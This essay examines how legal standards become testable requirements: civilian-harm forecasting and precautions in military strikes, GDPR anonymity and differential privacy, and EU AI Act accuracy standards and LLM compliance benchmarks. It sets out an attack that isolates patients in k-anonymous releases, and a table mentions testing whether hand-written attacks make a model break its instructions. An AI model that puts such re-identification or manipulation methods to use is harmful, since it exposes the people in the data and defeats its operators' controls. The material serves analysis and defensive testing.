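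Referring a decision to a superior may also change little. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 casualties. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. The Pentagon stopped using cut-offs in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. But Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Woods and Deptula could both be right, since a limit can protect people near the targets and still prolong a war.

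### Testing a forecast of harm

Suppose analysts gave each of 100 strikes a 20% chance of killing at least one civilian. If the forecasts were calibrated, about 20 of the strikes should have done so. Investigators find that 35 did, so the forecasts were too low. Luck could explain 22 or 24, but if the forecasts were right and the strikes were independent, 35 or more would occur only about once in 3,000 such sets.

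Raising every forecast to 35% would correct the average without making the forecasts very useful. If 5 of the 50 strikes on warehouses killed a civilian, and 30 of the 50 strikes on blocks of flats did, better forecasts would be 10% for warehouses and 60% for flats. Testers can measure the improvement with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an outcome is 1 if a civilian died and 0 if not. A lower score is better, and the uniform forecast scores about 0.23 while the separate forecasts score about 0.17.

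The estimate of civilian deaths needs its own test. A strike certain to kill one civilian and a strike with a 1% chance of killing 100 both kill one civilian on average. A commander might treat them very differently, so the requirement should cover the chance of a very large loss as well as the average.

Testing casualty estimates requires counting the actual deaths. Marc Garlasco, a former US targeting official who later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily in 2021 that the US military never checked its predictions against actual deaths. He recalled that planners for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had used old census figures. A Pentagon spokesman replied that many factors affect civilian casualties, so it was generally impractical to measure how far one tool reduced them. Larry Lewis of CNA, a US research organisation, called such statistics practical and necessary, because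 predicted and actual harm differed.

Lewis has the better argument. Analysts can check whether a tool's forecasts are accurate by comparing them with the results, but to find out whether it saves lives, they would have to know what would have happened without it. Errors in either direction do harm. Defense Daily has quoted the argument that better estimates would give commanders more freedom where the present ones exaggerate the danger.

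Israel's early forecasts in Gaza had similar problems. Kingsley reports that the military divided the territory into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each. Officers typically assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as the surrounding area. If 75% of a sector's residents had fled, a building that once housed 40 people would count as holding 10, even if 60 displaced relatives had moved in. Power cuts also disconnected phones whose owners were still there. American special operations officers repeatedly warned that the model was producing dangerously inaccurate estimates. Israeli reviews rarely counted the civilians killed, so officers could hardly check the estimates. The Israeli military did not address questions about the model in its statement to the Times.

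Testers also have to account for strikes that never took place, because a model's estimates can affect which strikes go ahead. Imagine 200 houses with five people in each. A model estimates that there are three people in each of 100 houses and seven in each of the other 100, so its errors cancel out. If commanders attack only the houses with an estimate below five, they attack the 100 houses where the model was too low. They expect 300 people to be inside, but there are 500. The armed force could discover this before the strikes by having observers count the people in a random sample of houses, including ones it does not plan to attack.

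Such checks need permanent staff. Finkelstein (2025) reported in *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm* that the US defence department had marked its civilian harm mitigation programme for elimination.

### When commanders agree on the forecast

Suppose two commanders receive the same forecast for the farmhouse: a strike would kill four people and stop the shelling for six hours. Such forecasts have been accurate for past strikes, and both commanders believe this one. One orders the strike and the other refuses. They agree on what will happen but disagree about whether four deaths are excessive for six hours without shelling, so a better camera would not settle their disagreement.

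*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) investigated how reliably people make this judgement. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the study surveyed 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers and 960 members of the US public. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much incidental harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

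The researchers looked at whether people agreed with each other, responded to relevant facts and resisted bias. Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers responded to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing in their judgements. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

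Lawyers have challenged this kind of research. Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* responds to Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen, who objected that a different survey's scenarios lacked context and that it asked people to judge an attack's consequences instead of its anticipated results. A real commander knows far more than a survey can describe. More detail might bring people's judgements closer together, or it might give them more to disagree about. A developer who tests software on short written scenarios faces the same lack of context.

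The findings undermine any single set of "correct" answers for testing proportionality. Suppose a developer shows the farmhouse case to ten officers. Six call the attack proportionate and four excessive, so the developer records "proportionate" as the correct answer. Software that agrees with the four then loses a mark. A panel from another country might have split the other way, and the same software would have gained one. A score of 95% on such a test means the software usually agrees with the majority of one panel. Developers should therefore report who was on the panel and how they split on each case. They can still use cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as destroying a full block of flats to kill one lookout.

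The experts in the study responded to relevant facts, so testers can also check whether software does, even without an agreed answer. Testers could raise the expected deaths from 4 to 40, leave everything else unchanged and check that the software does not become more favourable to the attack. They could also list the same facts in a different order and check that the recommendation stays the same. These tests would expose some bad systems, but a program that approved every attack expected to kill fewer than 1,000 people could pass both.

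### Proposals to calculate proportionality

The simplest formula would allow an attack if

expected civilian deaths ≤ k × military advantage,

where k is the number of deaths acceptable for each unit of advantage. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody can say what this coefficient should be. The team had hoped that experts would help them find it. The formula also needs a unit of advantage that covers a silent battery, a captured hill and a dead general. INSS likewise accepts that no general formula exists. Writing the comparison in formal logic would not supply the missing number either.

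Decision analysis is a more modest proposal. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* describes two reasons why Slovic and Cohen recommend it to military leaders. People become numb as deaths increase, so each additional death matters less to them. They also tend to put national security first when it appears to conflict with saving lives, because that choice is easier to defend.

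For the truck, an analyst might compare two options. Striking now would silence the battery for six hours and kill four civilians. Striking after the truck leaves the house would kill one civilian but silence the battery for only three hours, because the crew would have had time to unload some of the shells. Striking now would therefore gain three hours and kill three more civilians, so it is the better option only if an extra hour is worth more than a civilian's life.

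The calculation makes the trade between deaths and hours explicit and can reveal inconsistency. A commander who accepted four deaths to gain six hours on Monday but refused two deaths for the same gain on Tuesday would at least have to explain the difference. But the analyst has no way to test the value assigned to an hour, and a commander who wants to attack can adjust that value until the calculation supports attacking. Choosing the better of two options also doesn't show that the attack is lawful, because both may cause excessive harm.

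Developers could instead train a model on commanders' past decisions. This avoids choosing k openly, but the model would learn from those decisions whether or not they were lawful. A model trained on Israeli approvals from October 2023 might treat a risk of 20 deaths as normal, while one trained on earlier conflicts would treat it as extraordinary. Even if the law allowed software to make this judgement, someone would still have to choose whose decisions it copied.

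*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up to the experiments, argues that the experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on whether they can give practical guidance. It turns to virtue ethics, which evaluates the character of the person who acts. That approach may be sensible for training officers, but it doesn't give engineers anything to calculate.

### Precautions as requirements

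Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute draws a practical conclusion from the disagreement. He thinks that applying proportionality should focus on what an armed force does before deciding to attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. The duties to take precautions already cover much of the first part, and they are easier to turn into requirements because they describe things people do. For an attack on the truck, the armed force might write these:

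| Legal duty | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | The operator identifies the truck again within 60 seconds before launch | Replace the truck with a similar civilian one during exercises and count how many operators notice |
| Keep the harm forecast current | The system blocks approval if the last check of the house is more than 15 minutes old | Enter checks of different ages, including ones with missing times |
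| Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | The weapon obeys an abort order until 8 seconds before impact | Send abort orders at random times, with and without radio jamming |
| Choose means that reduce harm | The system shows a harm estimate for every available weapon that could destroy the truck | Compare its list with one that weapons specialists prepare |
| Warn civilians where circumstances permit | The officer records a warning or the reason for omitting it | Compare the records with recordings of the exercise |

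The first requirement resembles existing US practice. Under the 2015 instruction, someone has to identify the target while planning the attack and again before carrying it out. The second check is meant to catch any change of vehicle since the nomination.

Information about different things goes out of date at different rates. The instruction describes harm estimates as "perishable", and requires analysts to tell the commander about the additional risk if they have no image less than 90 days old. Ninety days may be reasonable for checking whether a house exists, but not for checking who is inside. Kingsley describes an Israeli strike in November 2023 on a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers had last checked his location and companions seven hours earlier. He had left by the time of the strike, which killed two women. A system with a 15-minute limit would have blocked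 the strike until someone checked again.

Testers should time the whole abort sequence, including the people in it, because an abort can come too late even when every component works. Suppose the weapon flies for 20 seconds and cannot change course in the last 8. If a child runs out of the house just after launch, the crew has 12 seconds to stop the attack. In exercises, the operator takes 8 seconds to notice, the commander takes 5 to decide and the signal takes 2 to arrive. The total is 15 seconds, so the abort comes 3 seconds too late. Crews do sometimes cancel in time. INSS gives the example of an attack that Israeli forces called off in May 2023 after they identified uninvolved people.

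Kingsley also describes two Israeli strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander. In 2014, the military telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small projectile on his roof before bombing the house. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. In October 2023, it attacked without warning and killed him and 20 members of his family. Because a warning can also let the target escape, a commander could argue that circumstances do not permit one when the target is a person, but that argument is much weaker when the target is a parked truck or an empty depot.

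Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so these requirements need exceptions. For example, a second look at the truck may be impossible if the drone has been shot down. For such situations, the US method has a faster version in which aircrew or troops near the target usually give the estimate verbally. The instruction describes this as a "degraded mode" that increases risk, and calls for a record that others can review later. An armed force that adopts the requirements in the table should keep similar records and count the exceptions. A lawyer can review each case if officers skip the second look in 5 strikes out of 100, but if they skip it in 60, tests of the normal procedure no longer show how the force carries out most of its attacks.

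## Data protection: from legal principles to measurable properties

Data protection law has been easier to express mathematically than the limit on civilian harm in war, since no formula can determine whether that harm is excessive. Mathematicians have exactly defined the data protection term "singling out" and proved which techniques prevent it. The term matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. A hospital that makes its records anonymous can publish them without following the GDPR, so it needs a way to show that nobody in them is identifiable.

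### Where the GDPR applies

The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Article 2(2) excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and member states' activities under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Military targeting therefore normally falls outside the GDPR. Video from the armed force's cameras over the road would contain personal data, such as number plates. Even if the force belonged to an EU state, the drivers of the 980 civilian vehicles probably could not rely on the GDPR.

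The exclusion depends on the activity, not the technology. A company that photographs number plates to develop traffic software must follow the GDPR, even if an army later buys the software. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law also applies when a state orders telecom companies to keep their customers' data for national security.

Police and prosecutors follow a separate law, Directive 2016/680, when they process data to deal with crime. Its principles are similar to the GDPR's but sometimes looser. For example, the GDPR limits data to what is "necessary" for the purpose, while the directive requires only that the data be "not excessive".

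In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, campaigners Guyot and Moyes (2026) call for a right to keep one's personal data out of military systems that recommend targets, and want companies to protect that right. Existing law does not include this right, but an armed force could adopt data protection tests as its own requirements.

### Singling out as a contest with an attacker

Recital 26 of the GDPR, an explanatory note, mentions singling out as one way to identify a person but does not define it. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, start from regulators' advice that identifying someone means distinguishing them from everyone else in a group, with or without a name. They turn this into a contest:

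1. A publisher holds a dataset about n people, drawn at random from a population, with one row for each person.
2. The publisher applies an anonymisation technique and releases the result, which may be a table, a few averages or something else.
3. An attacker sees the release, but not the dataset, and writes a description such as "a vegan born on 15 March".
4. The attacker isolates someone if the description fits exactly one row of the original dataset.

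An attacker can isolate someone by luck. In a dataset of 365 people, the chance that exactly one was born on 15 March is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%.

The attacker could make this guess without seeing any release, so even a publisher who released nothing could not meet a requirement that nobody ever isolates a row.

Cohen and Nissim instead compare the attacker with a guesser whose description is equally specific. If a description fits a share w of the population, the guesser isolates one person in a dataset of n people with probability n × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹. For a description that fits one person in a million, this is about 0.04% in a dataset of 365 people. An attacker who isolates a person 10% of the time with such descriptions must have learned something from the release. A technique is secure if no attacker can do significantly better than the guesser.

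The comparison must account for how specific the description is. If the test were only whether attackers succeed more than 37% of the time, a technique that published one person's complete row 20% of the time could pass.

### Why k-anonymity fails

A released dataset is k-anonymous if every row in it is identical to at least k − 1 others. Publishers achieve this by making values less precise, for example by replacing an age of 43 with "40–44", and by deleting values that would make a row stand out.

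Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients 320 yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. It puts the patients into groups of five and publishes only the answers that all five people in a group share, which will be about 20 per group. The release is 5-anonymous because the five rows in each group are identical.

However, only about one person in a million would give those same 20 answers, so the answers almost certainly fit nobody else in the dataset. The attacker then adds a condition that about one person in five meets, such as having a birthday in the first six days of a month. If the original records include dates of birth, the chance that the full description fits exactly one of the five patients is

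5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

The full description fits about one person in five million, so a guesser would isolate one of the 1,000 patients only about 0.02% of the time. Larger groups do not solve the problem, because this last step still succeeds about 37% of the time as k grows. The technique therefore fails wherever the shared answers remain specific enough, which they usually do because publishers try to keep the data useful.

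This result contradicts official advice. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of EU regulators, concluded that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out but that differential privacy, an alternative technique, might not. Cohen and Nissim found that differential privacy removes this risk and k-anonymity does not.

A lawyer could object that the attacker in the example does not know which attempts succeeded. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, takes a similar view of salary guesses in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In its example, an organisation correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which employee it got right, and the EDPB does not count this as identification. The objection does not apply to k-anonymity in general, because an attacker can be certain of succeeding against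 some k-anonymous releases. If the hospital sorted patients by exact income and published the lowest and highest income in each group, every published figure would be one patient's income. An attacker could isolate that patient every time if no two patients had the same income.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what a publisher releases. The publisher usually achieves this by adding random noise. For any two datasets that differ in one person's row, and any set of possible results S, the technique M must satisfy

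P(M(dataset 1) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(dataset 2) is in S) + δ.

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The number δ (delta), which can be zero, is a very small allowance for failure.

Suppose an outsider knows that 11 of a hospital's patients have a rare disease and thinks there is a 50% chance that another patient, Anna, has it too. If the hospital publishes the exact total of 12, the outsider learns that she does. If the hospital adds noise and publishes 13.4, the outsider learns much less. With δ at zero and a standard kind of noise, the effect depends on ε as follows:

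| ε | Most that Anna's data can multiply the probability of a result | Highest the outsider's 50% belief can rise | Average error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 10 patients |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 82% | 0.7 patients |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% | 0.2 patients |

Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy also prevents singling out. When δ is zero and the description is very specific, the attacker's chance of success can be little more than e^ε times the chance of succeeding by a lucky guess. In the 1,000-patient example, an ε of 1.5 would keep the attacker's chance below about 0.09%, compared with 41% under k-anonymity. With an ε of 5, the limit would be almost 3%.

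The mathematics does not determine which value of ε is small enough. *Optimising Recruitment and Sample Allocation in Multi-Site Rare Disease Studies* (2026) describes a project that chose 1.5 for its recruitment figures, citing common practice in healthcare and a balance between privacy and accuracy. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, know of no data protection authority that has set values for ε. A publisher can therefore prove that a release meets ε = 1.5 without knowing whether a regulator would accept it.

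Repeated releases make this harder. Two releases with an ε of 1.5 can together have an ε of 3, so the publisher must keep a running total. Combining exact figures that are harmless separately can also reveal personal information. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes the combined salary of its six engineers as €550,000. An internal report gives the combined salary of five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

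Cohen and Nissim prove that their own definition has the same weakness, because releases that each prevent singling out can allow it when an attacker combines them. The definition also assumes that the people in the dataset are a random sample and that the attacker knows nothing else about it. A technique that fails under these favourable assumptions cannot be said to anonymise data generally, but one that passes may still fail against a neighbour who knows one of the patients. The proof that k-anonymity fails the definition is therefore more useful to a court than the proof that differential privacy meets it.

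The proof also covers something different from what the law regulates. *Anonymization*, a review article, points out that differential privacy is a property of the technique, while legal anonymity is a property of the data and often depends on context.

### The game built from a US education law

Before researchers formalised singling out, *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* (Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues, 2018) had modelled the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which restricts what US schools may disclose about their students. Under its regulations, the test is whether "a reasonable person in the school community" without personal knowledge of the circumstances could identify a student with reasonable certainty.

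In their game, the attacker starts with public information about the students, such as their names, and with estimates of how likely private facts about them are. The attacker then sees a statistic that the school computed from its records and tries to guess a private fact about a student. The school passes if the statistic barely improves the attacker's chances. For example, if an attacker had a 10% chance of guessing a particular student's grade, a statistic with an ε of 0.1 could raise it to about 11% at most.

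In the FERPA game, the attacker has to learn something about a student, while the GDPR attacker only has to write a description that fits exactly one row. The FERPA work argues that differential privacy is enough to satisfy FERPA under a wide range of readings of the law, but Cohen and Nissim claim only that preventing singling out is necessary under the GDPR. They explain that FERPA and its accompanying documents describe the attacker and the attacker's goals in some detail. The GDPR refers more generally to means "reasonably likely to be used", which could include those of a journalist, a criminal or a foreign intelligence agency.

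A lecture from OpenDP, a project that develops open-source privacy software, divides this kind of work into five steps. Researchers choose a legal concept, analyse the law, build a mathematical model, validate the model by checking that it agrees with the legal analysis, and compare the model with a technique's guarantee.

### How European regulators assess anonymity

The EDPB's draft, which was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, sets three criteria for anonymous data. The data should contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person. Nobody should be able to link the data to other records about the same person. Nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from the data. Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

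A k-anonymous table seems to meet the first criterion as written because every row has a duplicate, but Cohen and Nissim's attack can still isolate people in the original dataset. The publisher would have to catch this problem using the other two criteria.

For inferences, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data, one produced with a person's records and one without. Suppose a bank trains one model on all its customers and another on everyone except Anna. If both predict that she earns €40,000, the prediction comes from patterns in the population. If only the first predicts her exact salary of €43,217, that prediction probably relies on her records. Brännvall and colleagues see the same comparison in differential privacy, which limits how much the two versions can differ. The EDPB's draft does not mention that technique.

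The EDPB had already addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024. Brännvall and colleagues explain that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant for every person, whether someone examines the model directly or queries it. Developers can test this with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model passes, the EDPB accepts the result only as evidence that it resists the attacks tried.

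Even that evidence can be weak. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. On 1,000 training records, it would produce one flag on average even if the model revealed nothing. Three or more flags would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so a tester could easily dismiss three real leaks as noise. A combined result for 1,000 people also reveals little about any one of them, although the legal standard protects every person. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to validate their methods on models with known leaks and report the smallest leak they could have detected.

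The result also depends on who receives the data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The comments carried code numbers that only the agency could match to names. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that such data are not automatically personal for every recipient. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) write in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that the same dataset can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The agency still had to tell the shareholders and creditors about the recipient, because the data were personal for the agency when it collected them.

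A requirement for anonymity therefore has to specify who will receive the data and what they are capable of doing with it. The EDPB warns that a recipient may be able to hire someone with better skills, so the recipient's own lack of expertise is not enough to make the data anonymous. A contract that forbids identification is not enough either, though it can support technical safeguards.

The European Commission has since proposed aligning the definition of personal data with the judgment, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor expressed "marked unease" about this in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed in October on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. That definition still applies,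 and in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

### Data minimisation

Under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, organisations must limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Engineers can measure how removing data affects accuracy, but the article does not specify how much accuracy an organisation must give up.

Suppose a hospital uses software to predict which patients will miss appointments. The software is right 84% of the time with 40 facts about each patient, 83.5% with 12, and 80% with 4. Over 10,000 appointments, using 12 facts instead of 40 causes 50 more errors, and using 4 instead of 40 causes 400 more. The hospital could probably not justify collecting 28 extra facts about each patient to avoid 50 unnecessary reminder calls. If the software were detecting cancer, the same loss of accuracy might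 be unacceptable.

The hospital could set its own requirement to remove any fact whose removal lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This is testable, but ten removals that each lower accuracy by 0.4 points could reduce it by 4 points in total. The hospital should therefore also limit the total loss.

An average can also hide a loss concentrated in one group. If one of the removed facts is whether a patient needs an interpreter, all 50 extra errors might affect the 500 patients who do. Accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points for them and stay the same for everyone else. The hospital also has to collect all 40 facts from some patients to learn that it needs only 12. It can limit the intrusion by running the comparison on a small sample first, but someone still has to decide how large a sample is necessary.

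### Erasure from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. An auditor can check whether a company has deleted a person's row from its database, but it is much harder to check whether the company has removed that row's influence from a model trained on it.

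The company can retrain the model without her data. This removes her influence completely, but it is expensive for a large model, especially if requests arrive every day. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing model instead. Brännvall and colleagues note that it is hard to verify whether any of her influence remains after this adjustment. Removing one person's data can also increase the privacy risk for other people.

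They also describe a company that tests its model before release, finds no significant leakage and deletes the training data. Anna then asks the company to erase her data. The test averaged over many people, so it reveals little about her, and without the training data the company can no longer compare models trained with and without her data. If it had trained the model with differential privacy, it would at least have a limit on how much her data could influence the model. The EDPB's draft does not address the legal question of whether a small remaining influence satisfies Article 17.

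Retraining a model does not change copies that are already on other people's computers. An erasure requirement should therefore cover what the company does before release, such as limiting who can download the model and recording which versions used whose data.

### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a contract or consent justifies the decision, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

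The word "solely" is difficult to apply because human involvement does not always count. Regulators have said that token involvement, such as a bank employee clicking "approve" under every recommendation, is not enough. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and each company could say the other was responsible. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

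SCHUFA could not have discovered by testing its own software whether its scores counted as automated decisions, because the same score might be an automated decision at one bank and only advice at another. A credit agency therefore needs evidence of what its customers do with its scores. It might require each bank to report how often it lends to people with low scores. If a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 such applicants, it probably draws strongly on the score, but the court did not set a percentage. A bank that refuses 700 could be reviewing each case carefully or applying a second automatic rule.

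Some conditions for meaningful human involvement are easy to check. An auditor can confirm that a loan officer has permission to overrule the software and can open the applicant's file. The auditor can also calculate that an officer with 480 applications in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. These checks can identify a token reviewer, but an officer who spends ten minutes on a file may still defer to the score. Experiments on how people rely on machines can provide better evidence of such deference, though they do not settle how much independent thought the law requires.

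### Why some terms could be formalised

Singling out suited a mathematical definition because it happens when a description fits exactly one row of a dataset, and anyone can calculate how often that would happen by chance. Data minimisation is harder to define this way because it weighs privacy against the usefulness of a prediction, and the two have no common unit, just as civilian deaths and military advantage have none. Erasure has an exact benchmark, the model the company would have trained without the person's data, but retraining can be too expensive and approximate methods are hard to check. Meaningful human involvement depends on how someone reasons about a case, which a log of their clicks records only indirectly.

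It also helped that a publisher may protect people more than the law requires. Researchers did not have to settle what a reasonable person in a school community knows, because they could assume a better-informed attacker and prove that differential privacy still worked. But a stricter requirement is useful only if people can still do their work under it, and the strictest form of data minimisation is to collect nothing. Even with singling out, somebody with legal authority has to choose ε, and so decide whether Anna is still anonymous when an outsider's estimate of the probability that she is ill can rise from 50% to 82%.

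## The EU AI Act: standards, benchmarks and compliance checkers

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU, contains many terms that are as open to interpretation as those in data protection law. The Act relies on a formal procedure for turning such terms into technical specifications, whereas the GDPR left publishers to choose their own value of the privacy parameter ε.

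The Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed rules for high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in certain products that already need an independent safety assessment. Articles 9 to 15 require high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for use, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

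Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not cover the armed force's cameras over the road. If the company that made the recognition software also sold it to the police, the Act could cover the police's use.

### How technical standards fill in the duties

The Act follows the usual pattern of EU product law. The legislation sets "essential requirements", which state the result a product must achieve and leave out the technical means. Standards bodies then write the details in harmonised standards. These are technical documents, unlike the open-ended legal standards that Korobkin contrasts with rules. The procedure has four steps:

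1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for a standard.
2. Their experts write a draft, and national members comment on it in an "enquiry".
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the Act, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this citation gives a standard its legal effect, the "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that those that use a standard remain responsible for meeting the Act itself.

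The standards are late, and the EU has postponed the Act's duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the delay was meant to give policymakers more time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines.

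CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July. Two others were at the enquiry stage in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's drafts *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry, May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
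| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In drafting, January 2026 |

The published standard covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it and still sell an inaccurate system. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry goes well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first version could therefore contain faults that reviewers already pointed out.

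### From "appropriate" accuracy to a test

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In its request for standards, the Commission explains that "accuracy" here means how well a system performs its task, not the statistic of the same name. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues work through how to turn this duty into a test, using the example of software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in pictures of moles. They find that the developer has to choose the metrics, the balance between them, the test data and the pass mark.

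The first example is an app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy". If 20 out of 10,000 people have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time but misses all 20 cases. Two invented programs do better at finding melanomas: program A finds 19 and raises 998 false alarms, while program B finds 12 and raises 10.

| Metric | Program A | Program B | Always "healthy" |
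|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 90.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Detection rate, or recall | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision | 2% | 55% | No alarms |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the detection rate and the share of healthy people cleared) | 92.5% | 80% | 50% |
| F1 score (combines detection rate and precision) | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0 |

Program A has the higher balanced accuracy and program B has the higher F1 score. Both metrics are common, so a developer could present either program as the better one.

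The developer could instead decide how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. If it is U times worse, A's errors count as U + 998 and B's as 8U + 10, so A is better when U is above about 141. The Act gives no value for U. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is ethically controversial in itself. Reporting each metric separately makes the trade-off easier to see, but the developer then has to set a pass mark for each.

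The test data matter as much as the metric. The Act requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for relevant groups, which should show whether errors fall mainly on one group, such as people with dark skin. Smaller groups are easier to miss, because testers may get the separate proportions of women, older people and dark-skinned people right and still have very few older women with dark skin in the test data.

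Whether Program A is accurate enough depends on how the hospital uses it. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supports family doctors who see the general population, lower performance may be enough.

The accuracy standard will probably not settle these questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to tell developers how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let them decide what level is acceptable. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, expect much of the assessment to depend on expert judgement, because there are no agreed thresholds for accuracy, bias or robustness. They warn that if each country translates the duties into tests differently, the same law will have different effects across the EU.

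Most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. A report that a program found 95% of melanomas can prove how the program performed on the test data. The developer's reasons for each choice determine whether that level was appropriate, and a regulator may reject those reasons.

### COMPL-AI

Researchers did not wait for the official standards. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the Act into tests for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, such as transparency and technical robustness, and derived 18 technical requirements from them and the related articles. Twelve of the requirements have benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. Some examples show how far a benchmark can be from the duty:

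| Duty in the Act | Technical requirement | What COMPL-AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Resist attempts to manipulate the system | Cyberattack resilience | Whether hand-written attacks make the model break its instructions |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Disclosure of AI presence | How often the model denies being human in 74 scenarios |
| Help users interpret the output | Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
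| Provide information that explains the output | Explainability | Nothing, for lack of adequate tools |

The first benchmark measures something fairly close to what the duty requires. The third measures something much further from it, because a recruiter may know that a model is 80% confident in rejecting an applicant and still not know why.

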